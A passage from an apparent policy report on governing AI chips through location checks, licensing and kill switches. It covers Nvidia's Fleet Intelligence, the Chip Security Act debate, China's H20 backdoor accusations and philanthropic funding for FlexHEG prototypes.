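Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but nobody has published a total from which to reliably calculate the share covered. Epoch AI's estimate of the installed base is in H100-equivalents, includes other companies' chips and stops at the end of 2025, whereas Nvidia's figure counts individual GPUs of several generations in late 2026. Nvidia also did not say how many of the 100,000 are outside the United States, or how many are new enough to prove their identity.

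The United States approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to each of two Gulf companies, or up to 70,000 in all (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Nvidia's own cloud service runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The tool has therefore spread well beyond a pilot, but it covers far fewer chips than the largest operators run.

Its potential reach is much larger. If Blackwell had completely replaced Hopper in Nvidia's sales at the start of 2025, and the total computing power of Nvidia chips had kept doubling every 10 months, chips that support the identity check would make up about 80 percent of that total by December 2026. The true figure must be lower because Nvidia kept selling Hopper chips after Blackwell appeared. Even so, the number of owners who install the software probably limits coverage more than the age of their chips does.

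Even with high coverage, an auditor looking for smuggled chips would need a list of the machines that should report, like the registry that Avellar and Grunewald propose. If a company had bought 10,000 chips and 9,200 were reporting, the auditor could then ask what had happened to the other 800. Nvidia may be able to compile such a list for its direct customers, but it would need records from server makers and resellers for many other buyers.

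### The dispute over whether chipmakers can comply

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The association, whose members include Nvidia, said that rushing to legislate such features could undermine global trust in American chips. The trade associations' earlier letter, which the technology industry group CCIA also signed, asked for a review that included NIST.

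Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, gives a different account of what Nvidia says in private. He told MIT Technology Review that when he raised the act's anti-smuggling measures in technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives answered, in effect, that of course they could do it. According to Infobae's report on the interview, they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it or respond to requests for comment. Foster said he had not asked why the company did not adopt tracking voluntarily if it was possible.

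Foster's account warrants some caution because he wants the bill to pass and nobody else has publicly described the conversations. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* quotes a former congressional staff member who considers Nvidia one of the bill's main opponents. That makes a private admission less expected, but more significant if it happened. Nvidia declined to comment for that article too.

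The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The association objected to requiring new on-chip mechanisms across the industry. Foster was describing one company's ability to meet a bill that, according to Infobae, would also accept site inspections and sworn statements. A company could be able to comply while its trade association still had reason to doubt an untested signalling system, especially for members with no equivalent of Nvidia's software. But it is hard to call a bill that accepts inspections "potentially infeasible."

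Fleet Intelligence is better evidence than either statement. It proves that Nvidia can identify its newer chips remotely, but not that the company can locate a chip whose owner is lying, which is the harder part of the problem. The check would cover over 100,000 GPUs if most of them support it. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the bill would also require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. Nvidia's wording leaves customers to present the evidence.

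Some opponents of the Chip Security Act accept location checks when companies choose to offer them. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* grants that companies have valid commercial reasons to do so, but argues that a government mandate would suggest growing US control over American AI technology. A check that Nvidia imposes on its foreign customers, for audits by a US agency, is close to such a mandate in practice. Sales abroad over the next few quarters may show whether customers care if the requirement comes from Nvidia or from the US government.

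The Standard suggests that Nvidia's requirement could ease some of the concerns behind the bill. If it did, a weak check already in use might reduce the pressure for a stronger one. Governments should therefore test whether a dishonest owner could defeat deployed features before accepting them as a substitute for legislation.

### Why metering and licensing cannot follow the same route

Fleet Intelligence reached general release about five months after its announcement, and Nvidia announced the first broad requirement within a year. That fits the shorter published estimates for a location check and is much faster than Scher and Thiergart estimated. The comparison somewhat overstates Nvidia's speed, because its engineers had started before the announcement and the estimates include a working delay measurement, which Nvidia's user guides do not describe.

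This happened quickly mainly because Nvidia had already built the expensive part, the signed identity check, to reassure customers whose data is processed on shared machines. Operators also wanted a dashboard for their own fleets. Once both existed, an inventory for BIS audits needed little new engineering.

A metering system can reuse only part of this. Fleet Intelligence records how busy each chip is and how much power it draws, and a regulator could use those figures if the owner cooperated. But the signature that Nvidia checks covers the chip's firmware and settings, not the work it has done. Operators want accurate readings for themselves but have no reason to pay for a meter they cannot alter, and no existing customer feature provides one.

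Licensing has even less commercial support, although Petrie thinks firmware could enforce it on existing chips, because no buyer wants a licence check that can stop a chip from working. Nvidia has publicly denied that its GPUs have a kill switch. It also designed the Fleet Intelligence agent so that it cannot change how a chip runs, which means Nvidia could not use the software to shut down a smuggled chip that it revealed.

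Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before connecting. Chipmakers have little reason to prepare for this on their own. A government should expect to start from a prototype at best unless it pays for the work or offers something in return, such as permission to sell licensed chips to restricted buyers.

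## Kill switches, backdoors and the dispute over the H20

Nvidia began campaigning publicly against kill switches in the summer of 2025, when China's internet regulator accused it of selling chips that someone abroad could track and turn off. The accusation concerned the H20, a cut-down H100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within US export limits. No public evidence shows that the chip had either function. The dispute is an example of a governance feature causing trouble before anyone had deployed it.

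### From a Senate bill to a summons

In April 2025 the US government halted sales of the H20 to China. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and in mid-July the Trump administration let the sales resume. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips, devices and software might contain deliberate backdoors, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems instead. In its AI Action Plan, published that week, the White House asked officials to explore "new and existing location verification features" for advanced AI chips. The plan did not identify the existing features, and a suspicious reader in Beijing could have taken the word "existing" as an admission that some chips already had them.

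The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia on 31 July. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates its statement. The CAC claimed that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light. It also said that US lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. The CAC required Nvidia to explain the H20's backdoor risks and submit supporting documents, but named no vulnerability, test or expert. The state news agency Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), in English, also mentions the lawmakers' proposal.

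Nvidia answered that its chips had no backdoors that would "give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to an AP report in Fortune (2025). It later gave its full argument in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. But on the weekend of 9 and 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster CCTV, said the H20 was not environmentally friendly, advanced or safe, and concluded that consumers could choose not to buy it (The Standard, *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*).

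### What China published as evidence

The Yuyuan Tantian article is the most detailed public case for a backdoor in the H20, but it describes only what Nvidia could have done. ChinaTalk's *H20 Hate From Official China* summarises the possible hardware routes as a shutdown triggered by certain physical conditions and a change to the chip's startup firmware. The other suspected route is CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, which customers regularly update.

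An English version on Futu News quotes an expert from the Chinese security company Qianxin, who thought a hardware backdoor that disables a chip would be fairly easy, though expensive, to add during production. The expert thought software, or a mix of software and hardware, would be more flexible. The article also argues that because almost all H20s go to China, sabotaging them would harm nobody else. Neither account reports a finding from an actual H20.

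The point about the H20's market is weaker than it looks. If the H20 uses the H100's circuits with parts switched off, a backdoor in those circuits would also be in chips that Nvidia sells elsewhere. Nvidia could more easily limit a backdoor to the H20 by putting it in the firmware.

The argument about updates is sounder. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips reject firmware that Nvidia has not signed, so every customer already depends on Nvidia not to sign harmful firmware. But this dependence would exist even without governance features, and a Chinese chipmaker that signs its own updates puts its customers in the same position.

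Nvidia could not easily disprove the accusations either. The Communist Party newspaper People's Daily asked it for "convincing security proofs", according to Notebookcheck's *China linked social media account escalates criticism of Nvidia H20 AI chips*. Another Notebookcheck article says the H20 has no hardware tracking module, but that does not rule out tracking, because a software check like the one demonstrated on the H100 would not need one. A convincing proof would require a design that both sides could inspect.

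### What happened to sales

The summons posed little threat. Geopolitechs explains that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty, and that the likely fines for a company were capped at 500,000 yuan. A formal cybersecurity review could do much more damage. The CAC opened one on the US memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and ruled on 21 May that the company had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

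Chinese authorities used informal pressure against the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that officials had spent several weeks sending companies notices discouraging the chip's use. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The notices threatened substantial sales. DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* cites a Reuters report from the week of the summons that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from TSMC. But no published figure shows how many purchases the notices prevented. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes a cool welcome for AMD as well as Nvidia.

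The H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, did little better in China. President Trump allowed its sale there in December 2025, and analysts immediately doubted that Beijing would let companies buy it, TRT World reported. In July 2026 the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By 17 November, Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper products, including the H200, to China.

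Beijing was slow to approve buyers, and Washington also complicated the purchases. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a New York Times investigation, says the Commerce Department had to review the companies involved. The chips are assembled in Taiwan but had to pass through the United States so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. A buyer worried about tampering would have reason to dislike that detour.

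Chinese officials' later comments concentrate on export controls. Asked on 12 November 2026 about reports that a Chinese university had obtained H200s, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she was unaware of the case and objected to the United States "overstretching" national security, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). Her colleague Guo Jiakun called the controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. On 4 December he warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Neither official mentioned backdoors or tracking in these reported remarks. In public, at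 least, the complaint had shifted from possible hidden functions in American chips to China's limited access to them.

### Testing Nvidia's argument

In its blog post, Nvidia treats kill switches and backdoors as one problem. It argues that a built-in control gives attackers a single point of failure to exploit, whereas good security relies on several independent defences, and that customers would stop trusting American technology as a result. It cites the Clipper chip as a precedent, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia does not object to optional software that customers control, such as diagnostics and performance monitoring.

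The comparison with the parking brake fits some governance mechanisms much better than others.

| | Location check | Offline licensing | Remote disabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker in control could do | Learn or falsify where chips are | License smuggled chips, or block renewals until honest owners' chips stop | Stop every chip that receives the command |
| What customers must trust others with | Their chips' approximate location | Renewing their licences fairly for years | The power to stop their work at any moment |
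| Resemblance to the Clipper chip | Slight, if software uses existing keys | Partial: outsiders hold keys the owner cannot replace, but cannot read data | Partial: outsiders hold a power over the device, but cannot read data |

The objection that a control creates a single point of failure applies most strongly to remote disabling. Anyone who stole the command could shut down data centres in many countries at once. Smugglers could avoid the switch by keeping their chips offline, so it would work most reliably on honest owners.

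How easily a chip licence can be forged or blocked depends on how many authorities must sign it. If any five of seven can issue a licence, a thief needs five keys to forge one, but three authorities can block renewals if they refuse to sign or their systems break down. Requiring all seven would make forgery harder but give each authority a veto. Longer licences would leave more time to repair a failure, but a smuggled chip would also run for longer before it stopped.

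Critics of the Chip Security Act apply the same argument to location checks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington policy group, warns that a flaw in the mechanism could expose the locations of chips in military and government systems, or let attackers disrupt them. Old chips might keep such a flaw for years. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the software would estimate a chip's location only to within about 50 miles and would run separately from the customer's work.

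Both sides could be right about different programs. If a program can only pass on a random number and return a signature, someone who hijacks it gains little, but a program with permission to change firmware would be a valuable target. A law that requires location checks could require the first kind of program, and outside experts could examine the code before it reached customers.

Nvidia's second argument is about customers' trust. It applies however the mechanism works, because a buyer can refuse a chip after wrongly suspecting it of having some function, as in the H20 dispute. *Transformer* suggests that backdoors and location tracking are the same problem for Nvidia, since both make overseas customers suspicious. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, makes a similar point in *DQIndia*, where it calls allies' worries about American technology unfounded but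 notes that some allies have already banned government use of certain US software.

The CAIS Action Fund replies that refusing to track chips also damages trust, because if Washington can't tell where chips go, it will restrict exports to whole regions, and the buyers it turns away will look to Chinese suppliers. The May 2025 text of the Senate bill similarly suggests that security mechanisms could lead to more flexible controls and larger shipments to more countries.

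This reply is persuasive for a cloud company in Malaysia or the Gulf, which might accept a location check in return for better chips. It offers nothing to buyers in China, where the check is meant to keep the most advanced chips out. How much a check reduces trust therefore depends on who is buying and what they could buy without it.

The 1993 Clipper chip let the government recover users' encryption keys. An AT&T researcher exposed a major flaw in it the next year. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, and political support collapsed.

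The CAIS Action Fund points out that Clipper needed special hardware, could expose the content of messages and relied on secret algorithms, while a software location check does none of these things. The distinction is convincing on privacy. Licensing and remote disabling don't need to read a customer's data either, but both could require special hardware and give outsiders lasting power over the device. For all three mechanisms, the most relevant part of the precedent is that buyers avoided Clipper because of who held the keys. Phone buyers could easily do without Clipper, but AI chip buyers may have fewer good alternatives, since Transformer judged in 2025 that Huawei's AI chips were far behind American ones in quality and scale.

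### The bill's text and the fear of what comes next

In the version quoted by the CAIS Action Fund, the Chip Security Act may not be read as requiring any mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This wording prevents officials from using the act to demand a kill switch, but it doesn't stop a chipmaker from adding one or Congress from requiring one in another law. The Action Fund's conclusion that the act forbids kill switches therefore goes further than the quoted text.

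The original bill also gave critics grounds for concern. CSIS describes a second phase, after the location requirement, in which the Commerce and Defense Departments would study further mechanisms, such as tamper protection or throttling, and could make them mandatory within two years. The Senate text required them to consider "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, falsely claimed that the bill included a remote kill switch, exaggerating a real provision that required a study.

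A later draft on the US House of Representatives website widened the definition of a security mechanism to include physical measures such as on-site audits, so exporters might not need a feature in the chip. But ITI complains that another later draft raises the possibility of requiring "workload verification methods".

Workload verification would be a much bigger step than a location check because it concerns what a customer is computing. A chip's location to within 50 miles reveals little about a company's business, but a record of the company's workloads could reveal when it is training a new model, how large the model is and perhaps which methods it uses. The CAIS Action Fund says the act checks "where chips are, not what they compute", which would not be true of a workload verification requirement.

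A FlexHEG certificate could reduce the exposure, but the device is still unproven, so legislators who want workload checks soon would probably have to accept more intrusive ones. Opponents who fear expansion also have a reason to resist even a harmless location check, since it would create a legal framework and reporting channels that a later rule could use.

### The trackers in the shipments

In August 2025, while Nvidia was denying that its chips contained spyware, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden trackers in some server shipments. According to CGTN's account of the report, the products came from companies including Dell and Supermicro, and the trackers were often small components on motherboards or elsewhere in the hardware. CGTN adds that such devices had been used for decades to monitor where US exports went.

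Nvidia's denial could still be accurate, because a tracker that someone adds to a server is not a feature of the chip. But the distinction is unlikely to reassure customers, since a device from an American supplier might report its location without their knowledge either way.

The trackers also complicate the argument against location checks, because investigators have used them in the absence of an open method. A published check that every buyer could inspect would be less threatening than hidden trackers, provided that it replaced them. A government that used both would weaken its own case, because customers would have no reason to believe that the published check was the only one.

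### Three explanations of the H20 dispute

The first explanation is that a feature in the chip caused the harm. Nvidia privately demonstrated a location check, possibly starting soon after the summons, and a Chinese official could see this as vindication. But that software was optional and meant first for newer chips, so it is not evidence of a hidden function in the H20. This is the weakest explanation unless unpublished evidence exists.

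A second explanation is that the American proposals alone were enough to prompt the summons. The CAC cited the lawmakers' call for tracking in its statement, and Geopolitechs considers the location measures the regulator's main reason for acting. The White House had endorsed the idea only a week earlier. On this view, Washington made the H20 harder to sell by proposing location tracking for other chips. The timing is not conclusive, though, because the bill had been public since May. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, notes that the summons also came two weeks after the approval of H20 sales and days after US-China trade talks in Stockholm.

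The remaining explanation is that Beijing wanted to favour domestic chips or gain an advantage in negotiations, and used the proposals as an excuse. The Ministry of State Security had recommended Chinese chips ten days before the summons. Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics told reporters that stronger domestic alternatives had turned Nvidia's chips into a bargaining tool. Chinese opinion had also soured after US officials described the H20 as a fourth-best product whose sale would hold back Huawei. Micron failed its security review in 2023, two years before the Chip Security Act existed.

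Later events fit this explanation well. Beijing was also slow to approve H200 purchases, and by late 2026 Alibaba said it was training its next flagship model on its own chips. But US restrictions had tightened by then, so Chinese companies would have needed domestic chips anyway. Charlie Chai of 86Research expected the pressure on Nvidia to be mainly symbolic because Chinese developers depended heavily on CUDA. If he was right, Beijing had reasons to avoid driving Nvidia out completely.

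The proposals and the preference for domestic chips probably worked together. The proposals gave the CAC a security argument it could support with American sources, and the growth of domestic chipmaking made that argument easier to act on. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say whether the summons would have happened without the bill.

### When preparation becomes visible enough to matter

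The explanations lead to very different estimates of the sales Nvidia could lose because of Beijing's reaction to early work. Nvidia's sales of less advanced chips in the China region were $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland, or $9.6 billion a year at that rate. If visible preparation raised the chance of losing those sales by 5 percentage points, the expected loss would be $480 million in revenue a year. That is almost ten times the $50 million assumed earlier for a FlexHEG prototype, although the lost profit would be smaller. If Beijing would have acted anyway, the added chance is close to zero, and so is the expected loss.

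The 2025 episode is most informative about the research stage. RAND and CNAS published proposals for chip mechanisms in January 2024, and no comparable summons followed for a year and a half. Once a bill existed, the CAC cited unnamed American experts, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law used the RAND and CNAS reports to argue that Congress might go on to require kill switches. Papers therefore seem to cause little trouble by themselves, but critics can use them when a government proposes a mandate.

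Prototypes probably work the same way, since a demonstration on a few rented chips does not change the chips that customers buy. Standards and manufacture-ready designs have not been tested in a comparable way. A finished layout that leaked from a chipmaker would be hard to explain, but a public standard might be easier to defend because critics could read it.

The commercial effect of features already in use is harder to judge from Chinese sales. The Standard reported that Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was already near zero by August 2026. Nvidia could therefore have lost little revenue there by making its own tracking software compulsory for some foreign customers that November. Sales to Southeast Asia and the Gulf would be a better measure.

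Whichever explanation of the H20 dispute is correct, a dormant function in shipped chips would add the risk of discovery. The CAC had to argue from bills and experts' remarks because it had no published finding to cite. If a Chinese laboratory took apart a chip and found an unused licence check, the regulator could show the circuit to every other government that buys from Nvidia. Keeping licensing circuits on sample chips in a laboratory would avoid giving the regulator that evidence, but the installed base would take longer to change if a mandate came.

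## Who has paid for preparation since 2024

Private donors have provided most of the money publicly committed to chip governance since 2024, mainly for studies and prototypes. Nvidia developed Fleet Intelligence itself. Much less money is visible for the two stages in between, standards and manufacture-ready designs.

### The 2024 FlexHEG round

The best-documented spending is a $4.1 million round for FlexHEG work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists nine recommended grants and their donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided $2.7 million. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, provided $1 million, and Blake Borgeson, a biotechnology entrepreneur, provided $0.4 million. The Fund had expected to distribute $1 million to $4 million. It warned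 that practical difficulties might stop some grants, but Baker and colleagues later counted the full $4.1 million as granted.

In its call for applications, the Survival and Flourishing Fund said it wanted to raise components from technology readiness levels 2 to 4 to level 6 or 7, with documented prototypes within 12 months. Reaching that goal would have moved most of them from Ansari's R&D level to the edge of his top level, but he still placed FlexHEG at the R&D level in his 2026 ratings.

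Individuals, charities and companies could apply, but the Fund could pay companies only in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. By default, recipients had to publish their designs and code under licences that let anyone reuse them. The Fund allowed exceptions for parts such as tamper-evident components, which attackers might defeat more easily if they had the plans. It said it was often willing to pay more for faster work and might add a bonus for finishing by an agreed date.

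Four reviewers, whom the Fund calls recommenders, assessed the applications. Each estimated how much good an extra dollar would do for each applicant, and the donors made similar estimates of how much to rely on each recommender. Software combined these judgements into suggested amounts, which the donors could adjust. The Fund designed this process to favour projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that everyone mildly likes. A grant is therefore only weak evidence that the recommenders as a group expected a design to work, although none of them publicly objected to any of the nine.

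| Recipient | Amount | Likely stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 | Prototype |
| Earendil, Security Layers Project | $778,000 | Prototype |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | $564,000 | Standard |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 | Research |
| TamperSec | $461,000 | Prototype |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 | Research |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 | Research |
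| Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec | $29,000 | Research |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 | Unclear |
| Total | $4,099,000 | |

The last column is inferred from the names of the recipients and projects. All nine grants are for general support, and only Earendil's two name a project, so the list doesn't show what each team promised to deliver. By this sorting, three device-building projects received about $2.47 million, or 60 percent of the money. Universities and Mila received about $1.05 million, and standards infrastructure $564,000. If the university and Mila teams were also building devices, the prototype share would be 86 percent.

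Tallinn's money went only to companies, while FLI's went only to universities, Mila and the Center for AI Safety. Borgeson contributed to all nine grants. The Fund does not explain the split. One possible reason is that a charity such as FLI finds it simpler to give to other non-profits. The round also appears to have been FLI's main grant for chips that year, since Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* mentions it and highlights no other grants for chips.

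At the $250,000 a person-year assumed earlier, $4.1 million pays for about 16 person-years of work. A full FlexHEG would take 52 to 92 under Petrie and Aarne's roadmap, so the round could start work on several components but not finish a device. On the assumptions in the earlier prototype example, the round would still pay for itself if it brought the rule into effect about three weeks sooner. If having the rule a year sooner is worth only $50 million, the round would need to bring it forward by nearly seven months. Both results assume that a chipmaker would use what the teams built.

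### Longview's call for work on existing chips

Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, offered more money the next year. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which closed on 6 June 2025, aimed to award $2 million to $10 million for work on any hardware-enabled mechanism, including FlexHEGs.

Longview prioritized mechanisms that could be in use within one to five years. It preferred firmware updates and add-on parts for existing chips, and it required proposals to suit leading Nvidia GPUs. Its preference fits Petrie and Aarne's lead times, which fall within that window for firmware and add-on parts but mostly outside it for new chips.

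The call invited five kinds of work:

- designs and prototypes, mainly for location checks, offline licensing, limits on how fast data can leave a machine that stores an AI model, and sensors that infer a chip's work from its power use or heat
- sealed enclosures that fit existing Nvidia GPUs
- attacks on new and existing security features, by hired teams or in competitions
- a research organisation to build FlexHEGs
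- workshops and conferences

The location project was the most specific. Other developers had already built a first version, and Longview wanted one accurate to within roughly 100 to 500 km that worked across many data centres. It also wanted researchers to test whether an owner could steal the key or mislead the system with delays, and to remove the need to trust the host processor. Running such a system permanently would cost much more than building it. Avellar and Grunewald's highest estimate for a landmark network, $12.5 million a year, is more than the call's entire budget. Longview hoped some applicants could offer location checks as a service.

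Rules had already created some demand for two of these mechanisms. According to Longview, recent US export controls suggested that data-centre operators could show where their chips were by reporting how quickly the chips replied to nearby secure servers. The controls also required limits on how fast AI models could leave machines in certain countries. Longview was responding to existing rules, whereas the FlexHEG round funded preparation for rules that nobody had proposed in detail.

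Longview does not appear to have published which grants followed. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* describes a private fund that supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, but doesn't name them or specify whether any of them works on chips. Longview offers the fund's first spending report to people considering a donation of more than $100,000. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the $2 million to $10 million Longview has spent, or whether any of it went to the attack tests. Longview has kept some interest in the subject, since it lists compute verification among the areas one of its programme officers leads.

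### The donors behind the research

Some of the same donors also support the research that calls for more funding. RAND paid for the study by Baker and colleagues out of operating income and gifts. Tallinn, Longview, the large US grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the company DALHAP Investments were among those who made or recommended the gifts. DALHAP also supported the December 2024 CNAS paper, through RAND.

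RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings, and CNAS says it keeps control of its own conclusions. The RAND paper is also blunt about how much remains unsolved, which a donor trying to sell a finished technology would not want to read. But when several papers recommend more money for chip mechanisms, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their institutions had separate funders.

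### What governments were asked to fund

In January 2024, CNAS expected chip companies to do the large majority of the development, because the mechanisms have to go into commercial chips. It suggested that outside laboratories could develop parts that the whole industry might share, especially tamper-proof enclosures. NIST would organise this work with DARPA and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry research consortium. CNAS also wanted a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of current AI chips.

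Its December 2024 paper assigned the work more precisely. DARPA would take on the riskiest early research. The Microelectronics Commons, a Defense Department network that helps move chip technology from laboratories to factories, would build early prototypes. The National Semiconductor Technology Center would support the results until industry could adopt them, perhaps by running a "grand challenge". A federal programme for advanced packaging could develop enclosures, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA could pay people who found flaws.

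Baker and colleagues later asked AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA to fund work on their list of open problems. They suggested finding skilled attackers through intelligence agencies or an international competition run by NIST.

Private donors have paid for part of this list. The 2024 funding round supported enclosures, early prototypes and standards work, and Longview offered to pay for attack tests. But donors cannot provide an intelligence agency's attackers or make a chipmaker adopt a design.

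Government money for the same work is harder to identify. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that the problems they described were generally neglected, and they named only two partial exceptions, the 2024 FlexHEG round and Longview's call, both philanthropic. Longview invited proposals to plan a larger effort on tamper resistance, such as a DARPA programme, which suggests it thought no existing programme covered the subject. This evidence is nearly two years old, and a defence or intelligence agency might not publish such work.

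The clearest public example is the British agency ARIA, which paid for the research stage by commissioning the three FlexHEG design papers. Its larger programmes in related fields have other goals. *Scaling Trust*, with nearly £50 million, funds tools and research to help AI agents work together securely. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offers £100,000 to £3 million per team, and one track is for new ways to establish trust between digital systems and physical devices. A team working on attestation or enclosures might qualify, but it would have to show that its work helps AI agents coordinate. ARIA reviews applications every quarter, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists 31 October 2026 as one of the cutoff dates.

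ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to use AI and mathematical proof to secure critical systems. In 2026 it offered £2 million to £3 million for a single team to attack systems that other teams had defended, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. That is at least as much as the 2024 FlexHEG round gave its three device-building projects together. Government agencies can evidently afford serious attack tests of sealed enclosures if they consider the subject their responsibility.

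### Companies that pay, and companies that hope to sell

Nvidia paid for Fleet Intelligence as part of its ordinary software business and gives it away, so its cost can't be estimated from a price. It probably cost Nvidia little, because the company already had much of the software. Companies also fund standards by having employees work on them, as Caliptra's founders do. None of this spending was mainly for governance. It produced parts that customers wanted for other reasons and that governance mechanisms could also use.

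Other companies would profit directly from a mandate. GeoComply specialises in locating devices, mainly for heavily regulated industries, and its software runs on more than 200 million devices. In February 2026, GeoComply and the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, published a paper urging Congress to pass the Chip Security Act. They expected location checks to become the main way of complying with the Act.

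They point to financial sanctions as a precedent. The US Treasury recommends that online financial companies use location data to avoid serving people in sanctioned countries, and US agencies have imposed billions of dollars in fines over the past five years. Those penalties give companies a strong reason to buy location software. A similar rule for chips could create new customers.

The same interest may explain why the paper is more confident than independent work. It describes a chip's secret key as "unextractable", which Tee and Happel doubt. It also says nobody can make a chip look closer to a server than it is, and does not mention the private lines that concern IAPS. GeoComply's experience could still be useful to a regulator, provided that someone with no commercial interest in the product tests it.

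Without a mandate, this market looks small. All suppliers would have to share the yearly landmark budget that Avellar and Grunewald estimate, and most honest owners gain little from proving their location to a stranger. A start-up would therefore struggle to attract investors, which is one reason to expect companies in this field to lobby for rules as well as build products.

### Why each payer stops where it does

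| Stopping point | Known payers | Identifiable sum |
|---|---|---|
| Research | FLI and Borgeson, ARIA, donors to RAND and CNAS | $1.05 million from the 2024 round |
| Prototype | Tallinn and Borgeson, donors whom Longview advises | $2.47 million from the 2024 round, and an unknown part of Longview's $2 million to $10 million |
| Standard | Tallinn and Borgeson, companies through staff time | $0.56 million from the 2024 round |
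| Manufacture-ready design | None known | None |
| Fielded feature | Nvidia | Unknown |

The 2024 round and Longview's call together total between $6.1 million and $14.1 million across all kinds of mechanism. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a major outside effort on FlexHEG alone would cost $10 million to $100 million.

Donors stop at the prototype partly because of cost. A single set of masks on an older 28 nm process would have cost half to three-quarters of the 2024 round. They also stop there because only a chipmaker has the full layout of its chip, which more money would not change. In its call, Longview expects that large chipmakers may design and make any widely deployed mechanism, and it asks outsiders for earlier-stage work: a product that works on existing chips, a proof of concept, answers to specific technical questions, or software protocols. Grants like those of 2024 are also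 unattractive to chipmakers because the duty to publish designs would give competitors whatever they developed.

Chipmakers stop earlier on governance than on security because their customers pay only for security. Some security work could still help governance. Longview reports that AI companies are hiring hardware security experts to protect their models from theft, and CNAS points out that defending a model and defending a governance mechanism involve many of the same attacks. Customers could therefore pay for better enclosures and encrypted links between chips. They are much less likely to pay for protection that also works against the chip's owner, which governance requires, because they want to keep thieves out while staying in control themselves.

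Government agencies have a different difficulty, because no single agency is responsible for the subject. BIS would use the results, but it enforces export rules rather than developing chips, and GeoComply and the American Security Fund describe it as chronically short of staff and money. NIST writes standards, and DARPA usually supports early, risky research and relies on others to turn it into products. The December 2024 CNAS paper divided the work among six organisations and programmes, but each could do its part well without anyone being responsible for getting a working mechanism into a chip. CNAS's first report had asked the White House to set up a NIST-led group to coordinate getting these mechanisms into all export-controlled data-centre AI chips.

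The same report suggested a way to reward chipmakers without public funding. Governments have encouraged vaccine development by guaranteeing a market for a successful product in advance. CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department offer chip companies similar "advance export market commitments". If they built specified security features, the department would, for example, relax its policy towards lower-risk customers in China or promise not to extend export controls to new countries.

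A modest promise could be enough. Designing blocks to go inside AI chips and keeping them current at four chipmakers would cost about $36 million over six years, according to the earlier calculation. If half the price of a $30,000 chip were profit, the companies could recover that by selling 2,400 extra chips in total. Even if delays and redesigns made the work ten times as expensive, 24,000 extra chips would cover it.

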